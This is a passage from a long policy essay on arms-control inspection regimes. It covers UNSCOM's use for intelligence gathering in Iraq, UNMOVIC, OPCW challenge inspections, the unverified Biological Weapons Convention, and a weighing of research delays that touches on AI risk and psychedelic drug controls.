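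Governments had satellites and spy planes, and many also knew what their own companies had sold to Iraq. The Washington Institute, an American think tank, notes that most were reluctant to share such embarrassing information until UNSCOM had shown that it could be discreet. The inspectors therefore had to keep the trust of both Iraq and the governments that supplied intelligence, but each secret they kept for a government gave Iraq more reason to suspect a private arrangement.

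Iraq's methods of concealment made the problem worse. The units that hid weapons and documents also guarded Saddam Hussein, and they used the same encrypted radio frequencies for both jobs. Anyone who listened in to track a convoy of documents would also learn how the president's protection worked. Even an honest search for weapons would therefore produce information that was very useful to a government that wanted him removed from power.

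UNSCOM began intercepting radio communications in Iraq in 1996. Klevnas's *Simple summary of UNSCOM and spying?* reproduces a Washington Post report of January 1999 describing how. Scott Ritter, an inspector and former American marine, had proposed that Israel supply commercial radio scanners, and Rolf Ekeus, the Swedish diplomat who ran UNSCOM, approved the plan. Inspectors carried the scanners around Iraq and sent the recordings to Israel, Britain and the United States, because UNSCOM couldn't decode them itself.

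In March 1998 the United States took over and installed automatic equipment that sent the signals by satellite to the National Security Agency (NSA), the American eavesdropping service. Only UNSCOM's new chairman, the Australian diplomat Richard Butler, and his American deputy could see the results. The NSA provided partial transcripts, whereas Israel had provided full ones. American officials said they passed on everything relevant to UNSCOM's work, but UNSCOM could not check this. Its staff grew suspicious enough that the Americans let some of them examine raw material at NSA headquarters. Ritter told Vest and Madsen (1999) that the British withdrew their own personnel when the Americans would not explain how they planned to use the data.

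This could happen without anyone at UNSCOM being disloyal. UNSCOM had access to Iraq, and the United States could decode the material collected there, so the United States also decided how much of it to share.

### The disclosures of 1999

The arrangement became public on 6 January 1999, when the Washington Post and the Boston Globe reported that UNSCOM had helped the United States to eavesdrop on Saddam Hussein's security forces. Butler said UNSCOM had never spied for anybody. *'Spying' by UNSCOM Denied* (Lippman and Goshko, 1999) noted that the State Department's denial was narrower. Its spokesman, James Rubin, said the United States had not worked with UNSCOM to collect information "for the purpose of undermining the Iraqi regime". His statement did not address what the United States had done with information collected for another purpose.

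Within two days, officials confirmed the eavesdropping. They also confirmed that Washington had kept material UNSCOM did not need, including some that might have helped to destabilise Saddam Hussein. They called this material a bonus and said it had proved of little value.

On 2 March, a more serious report by Gellman (1999) in the Washington Post described a second operation that UNSCOM's leaders had known nothing about. In March 1996, with Iraq's consent, UNSCOM had begun sending pictures from its remote cameras to Baghdad by radio through a chain of relay stations, so inspectors no longer had to drive out to collect tapes. The American technicians who built the relays were intelligence operatives, and they had hidden antennas in the structures to pick up microwave links between Iraqi commanders and their troops. Such beams are narrow and hard to intercept from aircraft or satellites, so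 a station on the right hilltop was valuable. Most of the traffic was ordinary military business unrelated to banned weapons.

According to Gellman's sources, the United States did not tell Ekeus or Butler, but the CIA told the American deputy, to help keep headquarters staff from interfering. Officials said they had weighed the danger of discrediting international arms control, but thought discovery unlikely and the stakes high enough to justify the risk. One said the United States did not want its access to depend on a multinational body that might change how it worked.

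No official confirmed this account in public. Rubin said he could neither confirm nor deny it, and spokesmen for the CIA, the Pentagon and the White House declined to repeat their earlier categorical denials. Mother Jones' *Clinton's Other War* (1999) quotes an exchange in which a Pentagon spokesman, asked where he drew the line between spying and gathering information, said he didn't draw one and didn't need to.

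Ekeus thought the story could not be true. The relay stations stood in the open, and he said Iraqi agents were constantly taking them apart and would have noticed anything odd. In 2002, however, he accused the United States and other countries of manipulating inspections for their own ends. According to BBC News, he said the Americans had sought information on how Iraq's security services were organised and where Saddam Hussein was. His accusation supports the general charge of spying but does not settle whether the antennas existed. Gellman cites documents as well as several officials, and his account is detailed enough to be credible. However, it relies on anonymous sources, and nobody has produced a relay station with an antenna inside.

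Other allegations have weaker support. According to the Arms Control Association, the first press reports claimed that the intercepted material helped the United States choose targets for its December 1998 bombing of Iraq. Ritter alleged that an inspection team that included nine CIA officials might have orchestrated an attempted coup in June 1996, but according to CBS News, the New York Times found that he did not prove all his claims.

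In the first operation, UNSCOM knowingly exchanged access for help and then lost control of the results. A rule about sharing intelligence could have dealt with this. In the second, if the report is right, the United States gave UNSCOM a better camera system and used it, without permission, as cover for its own eavesdropping. Only control over the equipment and the people who maintained it could have prevented that.

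### A redesigned inspectorate

The inspectors had left Iraq by the time these stories appeared. Iraq ended its cooperation in October 1998, UNSCOM withdrew in December shortly before American and British air strikes, and Iraq never let it back. The spying can't explain all of Iraq's resistance, because Iraq had obstructed inspectors since 1991, years before anyone brought in a scanner. But the disclosures showed that one of Iraq's main accusations was partly true, when the Security Council was already divided about what to do next.

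A UN panel advised in 1999 that inspectors should be UN employees wherever possible and that monitoring should serve only the Council's resolutions. That December the Council replaced UNSCOM with the UN Monitoring, Verification and Inspection Commission (UNMOVIC). Hans Blix, a former head of the IAEA, became its chairman.

| | UNSCOM | UNMOVIC |
|---|---|---|
| Inspectors | Mostly on loan from governments | Almost all UN employees, on fixed or short contracts |
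| Equipment | Mostly from governments | Mostly bought by the UN |
| Intelligence | Some material went to the governments that helped | Governments could give it but got none back |
| Samples | Sometimes tested by a single national laboratory, with no portion for Iraq | Tested by at least two laboratories, with a portion for Iraq |
| Training | Usually a few days, then learning on the job | Several weeks |

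The changes had drawbacks. UNMOVIC's *Observations and Lessons Learned* says that many countries lent UNSCOM their best experts in its early years. People who have made chemical or biological weapons in bulk come from very few states, so an inspectorate that wants broad geographical representation will find it harder to hire them. UNSCOM also sent its first team to Iraq within two months of its creation. UNMOVIC had far longer to prepare, mainly because Iraq did not admit it until November 2002.

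UNMOVIC's inspectors then worked for less than four months. By the end of February 2003 it had more than 200 staff in Iraq. With the help of an international panel of experts, it ruled that Iraq's new Al Samoud-2 missile could exceed the permitted range, and Iraq began destroying its stock under supervision. Iraq also dug up the remains of bombs built for biological agents that it said it had buried in 1991. Together with earlier finds, these accounted for 128 of 157 bombs, according to the Arms Control Association's *Inspectors' Accomplishments in Iraq, 2002-2003*. UNMOVIC found no stockpiles of chemical or biological weapons, and neither did the later American-led search.

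Nothing like the disclosures of 1999 has emerged about UNMOVIC's own equipment. This is some evidence that the redesign worked, but a few months without a scandal do not prove much, since UNSCOM's cameras had been sending pictures by radio for three years before Gellman's report appeared. UNMOVIC was still not independent of national intelligence. Governments lent it surveillance aircraft, and *The Lead-up to Renewed Inspections*, part of a report by the US Senate's intelligence committee, says that American agencies set up a support staff of 12 to 18 people for the UN inspectors. The new rule restricted what governments could get from UNMOVIC, but they still had considerable influence over where it looked.

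The redesign could not solve the problem that mattered most in 2003, which was that Iraq could not prove its weapons were gone because it had secretly destroyed many of them along with the records. UNMOVIC still listed the nerve agent VX among the unresolved questions that March, the month the United States and its allies invaded. Better inspectors had made the evidence more trustworthy, but no inspectorate could give governments the certainty they wanted that the weapons no longer existed.

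### An imposed regime

On the definitions used here, the inspections were verification because their purpose was to find banned weapons, even though UNSCOM watched factories, laboratories, ministries and military sites and its successor sometimes searched private homes. The American use of the inspections was surveillance. The intercepted messages went to foreign governments, at least one of which kept material for purposes outside the mandate. Under Buchanan and Keohane's standard, this counts against UNSCOM's integrity, more heavily for the scanners, which it authorised, than for the antennas, which it never did.

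Iraq agreed to the inspection regime as a defeated state under sanctions. Ekeus (2000) called resolution 687 the "cease-fire resolution", and Iraq's alternative to accepting it was continued war. Since Iraq had invaded Kuwait, its reluctance did not make the inspections illegitimate, just as a democracy's objection would not discredit a body meant to restrain its unjust war. This reasoning does not extend to ordinary Iraqis, who had no say in the invasion or the settlement and suffered under economic sanctions tied to disarmament.

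Iraq could not lawfully amend the terms or withdraw. The Security Council could change them, and did so when it replaced UNSCOM, but this took a year, during which there were no inspections. Ekeus has called the dissolution of UNSCOM a "blunder", according to UNA-UK, a British charity that supports the United Nations. The Council was also best placed to prevent abuse, but it was compromised because the United States, the state accused of spying, was a permanent member.

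The inspections seem to have prevented little useful research in Iraq. The country could keep developing missiles with a range of up to 150 kilometres, and civilian biology remained legal under monitoring. The sanctions did far more damage to the economy, hospitals and universities. However, the effects of inspections and sanctions can't be entirely separated, since slow or disputed inspections prolonged the sanctions.

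### Regimes that states join freely

When Gellman asked whether spying through UNSCOM would harm arms control elsewhere, Rubin answered that Iraq was unique because other arrangements are voluntary. But close associates of Butler told Gellman he had said that such spying could only help those who reject serious arms control, and that he and Ekeus would have been "played for suckers" if the story was true.

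Rubin had a point about scale. A state that negotiates its own inspections can keep inspectors out of its military headquarters and use managed access to hide secrets unrelated to the treaty, which leaves less for a spy to collect. UNMOVIC itself doubts that the power to go anywhere at any time will be a model for future inspections.

But a state has the same motive to spy whether or not the host consented to inspections. The United States reportedly hid its antennas because the signals were valuable and it did not expect to be caught, and both conditions could hold in any closed country with an important army. Discovery would do more harm in a voluntary regime, since the host could leave and others might follow. That risk should make a careful government hesitate, but it may not be enough to prevent spying, because the spying state gets all of the intelligence and shares the damage to the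 regime with every other member.

The IAEA's inspections outside Iraq also depend on intelligence. The agency employs its own inspectors, but since the Additional Protocol it has had to look for undeclared work as well as count declared material, and governments often know more about where to look. It could easily adopt UNMOVIC's one-way rule, but protecting against hidden devices is harder. An inspectorate could bring several identical cameras or relays and let the host pick some at random to take apart before the rest go into service. This would have given Iraq better grounds for confidence than Ekeus's belief that its technicians would notice something, though a host that dismantles monitoring equipment may also learn how to defeat it.

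## Chemical weapons inspection, and why biological weapons have none

Iraq admitted inspectors because it had lost a war, but the 193 members of the Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, have agreed to admit them. Inspectors from the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) in The Hague visit private factories as well as arsenals. The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 bans a similar class of weapons but has no inspectors. Each treaty applies the same ban to all its members, with no privileged group allowed to keep the weapons, so comparing the two gives some idea of the benefits and drawbacks of inspection.

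### How the treaty reaches a private factory

The Chemical Weapons Convention forbids using any toxic chemical as a weapon, including common ones such as chlorine. Inspectors can't watch every chemical, so the treaty sorts the riskier ones into three lists, called schedules. It also covers a broad class of other organic chemicals, because a plant that makes them might be able to switch to making weapons.

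| Group | Example | Who must declare | Usual notice of an inspection | Longest visit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Schedule 1: few uses except as weapons | Sarin | Almost every producer | 24 hours | Varies by site |
| Schedule 2: some commercial uses | Thiodiglycol, for inks and mustard gas | Plants handling over 1 tonne a year, less for a few chemicals | 48 hours | 96 hours |
| Schedule 3: made in bulk | Phosgene, for plastics | Plants making over 30 tonnes a year | 120 hours | 24 hours |
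| Other organic chemicals | Urea, for fertiliser | Plants making over 200 tonnes a year, or 30 tonnes of one containing phosphorus, sulphur or fluorine | 120 hours | 24 hours |

The OPCW's *Submission of Annual Declarations on Past Activities for 2024 and 2025* (2026) reminded governments that every member must declare its relevant chemicals and plants each year. Officials get the data from firms and, in Britain, also from universities, according to the UK government's *Annual Report for 2025 on the Operation of the Chemical Weapons Act*. National law makes the duty binding on private persons. The Australian Government (1994), for example, made it an offence to produce a scheduled chemical without the right permit, interfere with monitoring equipment or give false information.

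On a routine inspection, the team tours the plant, compares its production records with the declaration and looks for signs of Schedule 1 chemicals. It may also take samples. The host can ask for these to be analysed in a "blinded" mode, in which the instrument reports only matches with a library of treaty-relevant chemicals. This lets the inspectors check for sarin, for example, without learning the recipe for the firm's new pesticide.

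Chemical weapons inspection comes closer to surveillance than nuclear safeguards do, because most of the sites belong to private companies. But the inspectors examine tanks, pipes and ledgers, and have no mandate to monitor employees' private lives.

### Trade secrets and managed access

Under the treaty's confidentiality annex, governments can mark what they submit as confidential, inspectors sign secrecy agreements that outlast their employment, and a special commission hears disputes between states over leaks. The annex also exempts the OPCW from liability if its staff breach confidentiality, so a firm that lost a valuable formula through an inspector would have to rely on its government or on a case against the inspector personally.

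Managed access protects secrets before anyone can leak them. A host may remove sensitive papers, cover equipment, log off computers and limit sample analysis to the presence or absence of treaty chemicals. It may also let inspectors choose some rooms at random instead of opening them all. In return, it has to make every reasonable effort to show by other means that whatever it hid has nothing to do with the suspected violation. (Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, look for ways to check data centres that would likewise protect models and code.)

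There are few reliable figures on what compliance costs firms. A text in the legal database Indian Kanoon describes officials continuously collecting data, to deadlines, from industrial units across India, which suggests steady paperwork. Inspections are rare. The OPCW planned 200 industry inspections in each of 2024 and 2025, down from 241 per year before the pandemic. With roughly 5,000 sites open to inspection, inspectors would visit the average site about once every 25 years, though they visit riskier sites more often.

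The chemical industry's behaviour also shows that firms found inspection bearable. Companies helped to test the procedures in trial inspections before the treaty was finished, and in 1997 the main American trade association lobbied the Senate to ratify it. But the association did so partly because the treaty restricts trade in scheduled chemicals with non-members, and it feared losing up to $600 million a year in exports if the United States stayed out.

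As for stagnation, laboratories that make less than 100 grams of Schedule 1 chemicals a year for research or medicine are exempt from declaration and inspection. But one rule did hinder useful work. Governments had to give 30 days' notice before sending abroad any saxitoxin, a shellfish poison on Schedule 1 that is also used in diagnostic tests. In 1999, members removed the waiting period for very small medical shipments. The narrower rule gave the same protection, and the regime adopted it within about two years.

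### A challenge inspection, step by step

Routine inspections go to declared sites, but a government that wanted to make nerve gas would be unlikely to declare the factory. Challenge inspections are meant for this case. Any member may demand one anywhere on another member's territory, and the host has no right to refuse. Article IX of the Chemical Weapons Convention, *Consultations, Cooperation and Fact-Finding*, sets out the main steps, and an annex adds most of the time limits.

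1. The accusing state sends its request, with the information behind its suspicion, to the OPCW's Director-General and its Executive Council at the same time.
2. The Director-General checks that the request is complete and passes it to the accused state at least 12 hours before the inspectors land.
3. The Council has 12 hours to stop the inspection. It needs three-quarters of all its members, and must consider the request frivolous, abusive or clearly outside the treaty. Neither the accuser nor the accused may take part in the decision.
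4. The host takes the team to the edge of the site within 36 hours of its arrival. Inspectors can then watch the exits and check departing vehicles while the two sides negotiate access.
5. The host must let the team in within 108 hours of its arrival, under managed access. The inspection lasts up to 84 hours.
6. Every member receives the final report. The Council considers whether anyone broke the treaty and whether the accuser abused its right, in which case the accuser may have to pay some of the cost.

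The voting rule strongly favours inspection. Stopping a request takes 31 of the Council's 41 votes, so a state with a dozen loyal allies on the Council could not block an inspection. A rule that required a majority to approve each inspection would have favoured the accused state.

Yet no state has ever used the procedure. An accuser has to present evidence, which may expose a spy or reveal what its satellites can see. If the inspectors find nothing, the accused can claim to be innocent, and a guilty state has some time to remove evidence. The 12-hour warning and the 108-hour deadline could together give it five days, although chemical traces often last longer. The accuser must also expect a demand to inspect one of its own sites in return. The United States weakened its position with a 1998 law that lets the President refuse an inspection on national security grounds, an exception the treaty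 doesn't contain.

Instead of requesting challenge inspections, governments have asked questions, which Article IX also allows. In October 2021, 45 states used it to ask Russia about the poisoning of the opposition politician Alexei Navalny with a nerve agent. The treaty allows ten days for a reply, and Russia answered with questions of its own. Each year without a challenge inspection makes the first one look more like a hostile act. The threat of inspection may still deter some violations, but nobody can measure how many, and a government planning one probably knows that no challenge inspection has ever taken place.

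### What the inspectors have destroyed

The record on declared weapons is much better. Members declared 72,304 tonnes of chemical agents, according to WFUNA's *WIMUNNY26 OPCW Study Guide* (2025). The Chemical Weapons Convention requires on-site inspection and monitoring instruments wherever a member stores or destroys such weapons, so the OPCW did not have to rely on members' own reports. Russia and the United States held more than nine-tenths of the total, and both missed the treaty's final destruction deadline of April 2012. Russia finished in 2017, and the United States destroyed the world's last declared stockpile in July 2023.

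A state's declared stockpile may not be everything it holds. Syria joined the convention in 2013, after a sarin attack near Damascus killed hundreds of people, and handed over about 1,300 tonnes of chemicals, but the OPCW never accepted its declaration as complete. After the Assad government fell in December 2024, the new authorities let inspectors visit sites. According to Rev's transcript *UN Security Council Meeting on 3/10/26* (2026), at least two of the places the OPCW visited in 2025 may be sites Syria should have declared. By the time of that meeting, fighting in the region had put further visits on hold.

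### The removal of José Bustani

The OPCW's independence first came under serious strain in 2002. Its members had re-elected their first Director-General, the Brazilian diplomat José Bustani, unanimously and a year early. The United States, which paid 22 percent of the budget, then demanded that he resign, accusing him of mismanagement and ill-judged initiatives. Bustani believed the real reason was that he had been encouraging Iraq to join the treaty, which would have brought in OPCW inspectors and complicated the case for war.

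A motion of no confidence failed in the Executive Council in March. The United States then called a special conference of all members, which dismissed him in April by 48 votes to 7, with 43 abstentions. The American complaints may have had some basis, since the organisation was short of money and some other governments also disliked how he ran it. But nobody investigated the charges before the vote, and the members voted knowing that the United States, their largest contributor, might stop paying.

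Bustani appealed to the Administrative Tribunal of the International Labour Organization, which hears employment disputes for many international bodies. The tribunal set his dismissal aside in July 2003. The judges held that an official whom governments can remove at will is exposed to political pressure, and that Bustani had received no fair process. They awarded him his pay for the rest of his term and €50,000 in moral damages. By then his successor had been in office for a year and the invasion of Iraq was over. The ruling gave later directors a precedent, but it imposed no penalty on the state that had organised the vote, and the OPCW had to pay the damages.

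### Who may name the culprit in Syria

The next dispute was over whether inspectors could assign blame. From 2014 an OPCW mission investigated reported chemical attacks in Syria, but under its mandate it could determine only whether an attack had involved chemical weapons. A joint body of the OPCW and the United Nations could name the perpetrators, and it blamed the Syrian government for several attacks, including one with sarin at Khan Shaykhun in 2017. Russia, Syria's ally, then vetoed the renewal of the joint body's mandate in the Security Council.

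In June 2018 the members of the Chemical Weapons Convention voted by 82 to 24 to let the OPCW identify those responsible for chemical attacks in Syria. Russia objected that the treaty gives the organisation no such power and that the vote usurped the Security Council's role. The objection has some force, because the majority expanded the inspectorate's job without amending the treaty or getting the consent of the states that voted against. But the treaty makes the conference of members responsible for overseeing compliance, and the alternative was to leave the question to the Security Council, where Russia, Syria's ally, held a veto.

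The sharpest dispute was over Douma, where 43 people died in April 2018. The OPCW concluded that the weapon was probably chlorine. Two former inspectors disagreed, and a leaked engineering assessment suggested that somebody had placed the gas cylinders by hand. An internal inquiry found that the two had breached confidentiality and had not seen all the evidence. Bustani sided with the dissenters, and in 2020 the Security Council voted not to hear him. In 2023 the OPCW's new investigation team reported reasonable grounds to believe that a Syrian air force helicopter had dropped the cylinders.

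The 2023 report is based on a longer investigation than the leaked assessment, so it deserves more weight. The organisation still handled the dissent badly. Much of the evidence was secret to protect witnesses, so outsiders needed some assurance that people with opposing views had been able to test it. A published reply to each technical objection in 2019 would have helped more than an inquiry into who had leaked the assessment.

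These disputes continue. In *International experts convene in London to tackle evolving chemical weapons threats*, the British Ministry of Defence accuses Russia of still using chemical weapons. In October 2026 Russia, China, Iran and 15 other countries asked the UN Secretary-General to review his separate procedure for investigating chemical and biological attacks, according to the Russian state outlet Sputnik's *Russia, 17 Countries Urge UN Chief to Update Chemical Weapons Probe Mechanism* (2026). The procedure's core rules date from around 1990, so a review is reasonable, though some of the governments requesting it would have reasons to prefer a weaker procedure.

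### Why the biological treaty has no inspectors

That UN procedure matters more for biological weapons, because the Biological Weapons Convention has 189 parties but no independent inspection body like the OPCW (Prior, 2026, *With 189 Nations Bound By A Bio-Weapons Ban*). A small support unit in Geneva collects voluntary reports. A state that suspects another can ask for consultations or complain to the Security Council, where the accused or its allies may have a veto. The Soviet Union helped to write the treaty and then secretly built the largest biological weapons programme in history, with tens of thousands of employees. Russian president Boris Yeltsin acknowledged in 1992 that the work had continued.

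In 1994 the members set up an Ad Hoc Group to negotiate a protocol with verification measures. A draft by the BWC Ad Hoc Group (1997) would have required each state to send an initial declaration to a new organisation within 60 days, but the duty, the organisation and the number were all in square brackets, which mark text that has not been agreed. By 2001 the chairman had a complete text that provided for declarations, occasional visits to declared sites and investigations of suspected breaches. The United States rejected it that July, and the talks collapsed.

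The American government argued that the protocol would endanger trade secrets and biodefence work while doing little to catch cheats. Drug companies had pressed the concern about trade secrets. A chemical firm's secret is usually a process, which it can hide from inspectors by covering pipes or having them use blinded instruments. In biotechnology the secret may be the organism itself, and an inspector who left with a few cells on a swab could grow more. Russian officials had visited two Pfizer sites in 1994 under a separate agreement, and the visits reportedly made the industry more opposed to inspection. Firms also feared that a mistaken accusation of making germ weapons could ruin a vaccine brand.

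The objection about effectiveness is that a small sample of bacteria can grow into a large stock within days or weeks, in the same fermenters that make vaccines, and that a plant can sterilise its equipment before inspectors arrive. UNSCOM's experience at Al Hakam supports both sides, because inspectors eventually exposed the programme but did so through purchasing records far beyond what the 2001 text would have let them see.

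So the protocol would probably have missed a careful cheat. But declarations and visits would have made a large programme like the Soviet one harder to hide, since it would have needed false papers for dozens of sites. Managed access could have met many of the industry's fears, for instance by banning swabs on routine visits. Whether the protocol was worth having depends on the alternative, and the United States did not offer a stronger text in place of the one it refused. At the end of 2001 it proposed closing the Ad Hoc Group.

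### The talks in 2026

Members returned to verification only in 2022, when they created a working group to strengthen the treaty. Arms Control Today (2024) lists Russia's accusations that year of biological weapons activity by the United States and Ukraine among the events that prompted this. The group works by consensus, so one government can block any decision. The BWC Working Group's *Draft final report of the Working Group* (2025) records that the 1994 mandate still stands, though no one has used it for 24 years.

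At the group's ninth session in August 2026, delegates had provisionally agreed 93.5 percent of a draft report, some of it only informally, according to CBW Events' *The Ninth Session of the BWC Working Group* (2026). None of the text is binding until they accept the whole report. The United States raised questions about the words "legally-binding", and India wanted any verification to treat all states equally. Iran and Russia had objected to parts of the text in earlier sessions. NTI's *Biological Risks Are Growing. The BWC is Working to Keep Up* (2026) describes a deep split over export controls between states that want easier access to biological technology and states that insist on their right to refuse sales.

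The last session is due on 7–11 December 2026, before a review conference in 2027. The Italian ambassador who presided over the 2022 conference warned that without agreement the whole process "risks imploding". Even with agreement in December, inspectors would still be years away. The draft would create a body to advise on science, another to promote cooperation, and a further working group on verification. In a United Nations transcript, a delegate proposes topics for that group, such as quantities of agents and means of delivery.

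### Whether a treaty without inspectors is more legitimate

The Biological Weapons Convention has no inspectors, and it has closed no laboratory and exposed no trade secret. On Scherz's graded scale, an institution with so little power needs little more to be legitimate than respect for rights and the consent of democratic states, which the convention has. It may also do some good. CBW Events credits it with a major part in keeping biological weapons from spreading as widely as many people feared, although the weapons' unreliability and the fear of retaliation must explain some of that.

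The treaty's weakness is that it falls short of Buchanan and Keohane's standard for information. Nobody outside a government can tell whether that government is keeping the ban, so the treaty's benefit depends largely on trust, which the Soviet Union abused for about two decades. The consensus rule makes this hard to fix, because a single member can block a change that most of the others want. This is a form of entrenchment, though it protects whoever objects rather than a fixed group of founders.

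Without inspectors, governments that worry about a neighbour's laboratories still watch them with spies and satellites, but without managed access, a confidentiality annex or a duty to share what they find. Countries without large intelligence services have to choose whose claims to believe, and an innocent state that is accused has no impartial body to clear its name. When Russia accused Ukraine and the United States in 2022, the members consulted in Geneva and reached no agreed finding. Russia then asked the Security Council to order an investigation, and the Council voted it down. An inspectorate with limited powers could have visited the laboratories.

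## Psychedelic drugs and gene-modified crops: whether control blocks useful research

Even when control works, people go without a technology's benefits for as long as the rules hold it back. Critics can point to psychedelic drugs, which a United Nations treaty has confined to approved laboratories and clinics since the 1970s, and to gene-modified crops, which Europe stopped approving for more than five years from 1998. Nuclear power is a weaker example, because domestic decisions slowed it far more than international inspection did. Judging the restrictions on drugs or crops requires a way to weigh what people lose by waiting against the danger they avoid.

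### Weighing a delay against a danger

A halt can cost lives in two ways. Some people die whom the technology would have saved, and everybody remains exposed for longer to other dangers that it would have removed. If only lives count, a halt is worthwhile when

fall in the chance of catastrophe × people it would kill > years of delay × lives lost per year of delay

Suppose, using invented figures, that a technology would save 12 million lives a year but might kill all 8 billion people. A ten-year halt would forgo 120 million saved lives, which equals the expected deaths from a 1.5 percent chance of killing everyone. To save more lives than it loses on average, the halt has to lower the chance of catastrophe by more than 1.5 percentage points, for example from 5 percent to 3 percent. The required reduction is larger if the technology would save more lives each year.

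| What a ten-year halt postpones | Expected lives lost | Fall in risk needed to break even |
|---|---|---|
| 12 million lives saved a year | 120 million | 1.5 percentage points |
| The same, plus protection from another danger that has a 0.1 percent chance each year of killing everybody | 200 million | 2.5 percentage points |
| An end to all deaths, now about 170,000 a day | 620 million | 7.8 percentage points |

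A halt reduces risk only through what people do during it, such as safety research. If developers resume after ten years with the same methods, the halt has only postponed the danger.

The figure of 170,000 deaths a day comes from Bostrom's *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026), which measures the harm of delay in years of life. It assumes that people now alive have 40 years left on average, and that medicine developed by superintelligent AI could give them about 1,400, the average if they kept the death rate of a healthy 20-year-old. If the only choice is between launching such an AI now and never, launching raises life expectancy as long as 1,400 × (1 − risk of extinction) is more than 40, which is true for any risk below 97 percent. This threshold is high because the assumed benefit is so large, and it would fall to 33 percent if the AI added only 20 years.

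A real decision-maker could also wait while the technology becomes safer. Bostrom assumes that about one person in forty dies each year, so waiting another year is worthwhile only if it raises the chance of a good outcome by about a fortieth. At a 20 percent risk of extinction, a year's research would have to cut the risk by about two percentage points. For most of the values he tries, the best delay is a few years at most. He also lists ways a pause could go wrong. For example, work might continue in secret, enforcement might require a strong control apparatus, or a short moratorium might become permanent. He does not estimate how likely any of these is.

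In *Full speed ahead*, Haggstrom reads the paper as a case for rushing and calls that position abhorrent in present circumstances. In an online discussion, *Optimal timing for superintelligence*, one reader predicts that people will quote the calculation as a general argument for acceleration. Someone stresses in reply that it covers only one moral view. That view counts the interests of existing people and gives no weight to the loss of future generations.

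Counting future generations changes the result enormously. Bostrom (2003), in *Astronomical Waste*, estimates that each second of delay in settling the nearby galaxies forgoes more than ten trillion potential lives, even on his most cautious assumptions. He still puts reducing the risk of extinction ahead of speed. Galaxies last for billions of years, so a delay loses only a tiny fraction of the possible future, while extinction loses all of it. He concludes that lowering the risk by one percentage point would justify a delay of more than 10 million years. At that rate, a ten-year halt is justified if it lowers the risk by one part in a hundred million.

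Many philosophers would give less weight to people who may never exist than to people alive now. The argument also supports only a temporary halt. Bostrom's definition of existential risk includes anything that permanently and drastically curtails humanity's potential, and a ban that nobody could lift, which is roughly what Thiel fears, might do that. If a halt lowered the chance of extinction by one percentage point but had a 2 percent chance of lasting forever, it could do more harm than good by Bostrom's own standard. People who care about the distant future therefore have even more reason to care whether a rule can be revised.

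### When growth pays for safety

Leopold Aschenbrenner and the economist Philip Trammell offer a different reason to worry about delay, which is that richer societies can afford more protection. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) gives an early form of their model, in which

risk of extinction at a given time = constant × C^ε × H^(−β)

Here C is consumption, H is the amount of safety goods, and ε and β measure how strongly C and H, respectively, affect the risk. If both C and H grow tenfold, the world becomes safer if β is larger than ε and more dangerous if β is smaller. People also tend to shift their spending towards safety as they get richer, because another car adds little to a comfortable life, while staying alive is worth as much as ever.

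Bostrom summarises Aschenbrenner as suggesting that humanity is in a "time of perils", able to build doomsday technologies but not yet rich enough to spend heavily on protection. Faster growth could shorten this period and improve the chance of long-run survival, even if it raised the risk for a while. If the period lasted 100 years, with a 0.1 percent chance of extinction each year, the total risk would be about 9.5 percent. If faster growth cut the period to 50 years but raised the yearly risk to 0.15 percent, the total would fall to about 7.2 percent. If it instead doubled the yearly risk to 0.2 percent, there would be no gain.

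The model concerns growth in general, but a control body usually restricts one technology. A government could stop one dangerous line of research while the rest of the economy grows, which would hardly prolong the period. The objection is stronger against halting a technology that would itself drive growth or supply the protection, as supporters of advanced AI expect it to do.

### What the psychedelics treaty allows

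The Convention on Psychotropic Substances puts LSD, psilocybin (the active ingredient of "magic" mushrooms) and MDMA (ecstasy) in Schedule I, its strictest list. Article 7 (Centre for International Law, *1971 Convention on Psychotropic Substances*, 1971) requires governments to prohibit all use of these drugs "except for scientific and very limited medical purposes". The permitted work must take place in establishments that the government runs or has specifically approved. Anyone who makes, sells or holds the drugs needs a special licence or prior authorisation. Researchers may receive only the quantity they need and must record how they use it. Shipments abroad need permission from the governments of both the exporting and importing countries.

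Research is therefore legal under the treaty, and the preamble states that medical and scientific supplies "should not be unduly restricted". Each government inspects its own laboratories as often as it thinks necessary, with no international inspectors, and sends statistics to the International Narcotics Control Board, which may ask for an explanation if something looks wrong.

The drug treaties still reach further into private life than nuclear safeguards or chemical inspections, because they also oblige governments to punish people who break the rules. In 2011, police in the United States made about 660,000 arrests for possessing cannabis, which the 1961 drug treaty covers. Such policing counts as surveillance under the definition used here, because police have to watch and search private individuals. However, national authorities carry it out and might well do so without a treaty.

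### The fall and recovery of psychedelic research

Doctors once used psychedelics widely. *Psychedelic Research and the Need for Transparency* reports that more than 40,000 people received LSD between 1950 and 1965, and attributes the later slump in publications to prohibition. *The psychedelic afterglow phenomenon*, a review of how people feel in the days and weeks after a dose, includes 7 articles from 1958 to 1971, none from 1972 to 1998, and 45 from 1999 to August 2021. The review covers a narrow subject, so the gap doesn't mean that all psychedelic research stopped.

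Psychedelic research has recovered quickly. In *A Molecule-Resolved Bibliometric Analysis of PubMed-Indexed Psychedelic Research (2015–2025)*, Pastuszak, Jakuszkowiak-Wojten and colleagues (2026) found that the number of PubMed papers on psilocybin rose from 12 in 2015 to 194 in 2025, and the number on LSD from 38 to 117. The 2025 counts omit the last weeks of the year because the search was done in October. Both drugs stayed in Schedule I throughout. The treaty therefore allows a good deal of research when governments permit it and someone funds it.

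Ketamine, which also alters perception, allows a rough comparison because governments have never added it to the international lists. Pastuszak and colleagues counted 5,704 papers on ketamine, against 999 on psilocybin. Some of this difference must come from the treaty and the national laws that follow it. But hospitals have used ketamine as an anaesthetic for decades, which would have produced many papers under any rules.

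### Separating the treaty from other causes

*Why was early therapeutic research on psychedelic drugs abandoned?* (Hall, 2021) examines the claim, made by advocates of psychedelic therapy, that President Nixon's "War on Drugs" cut short a promising treatment. In *Illegal drugs laws*, the neuroscientist David Nutt blames the United Nations drug conventions for "perhaps the greatest restrictions of medical and life sciences research" and calls for the conventions to be revised.

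The dates make the treaty an unlikely main cause of the decline in American psychedelic research. The treaty took effect in August 1976, according to the United Nations' membership record, *Convention on Psychotropic Substances* (1971). The United States joined in 1980. Congress had already put LSD in the strictest category of US drug law in 1970, and Sandoz, the Swiss company that made the drug, had stopped supplying researchers in the mid-1960s.

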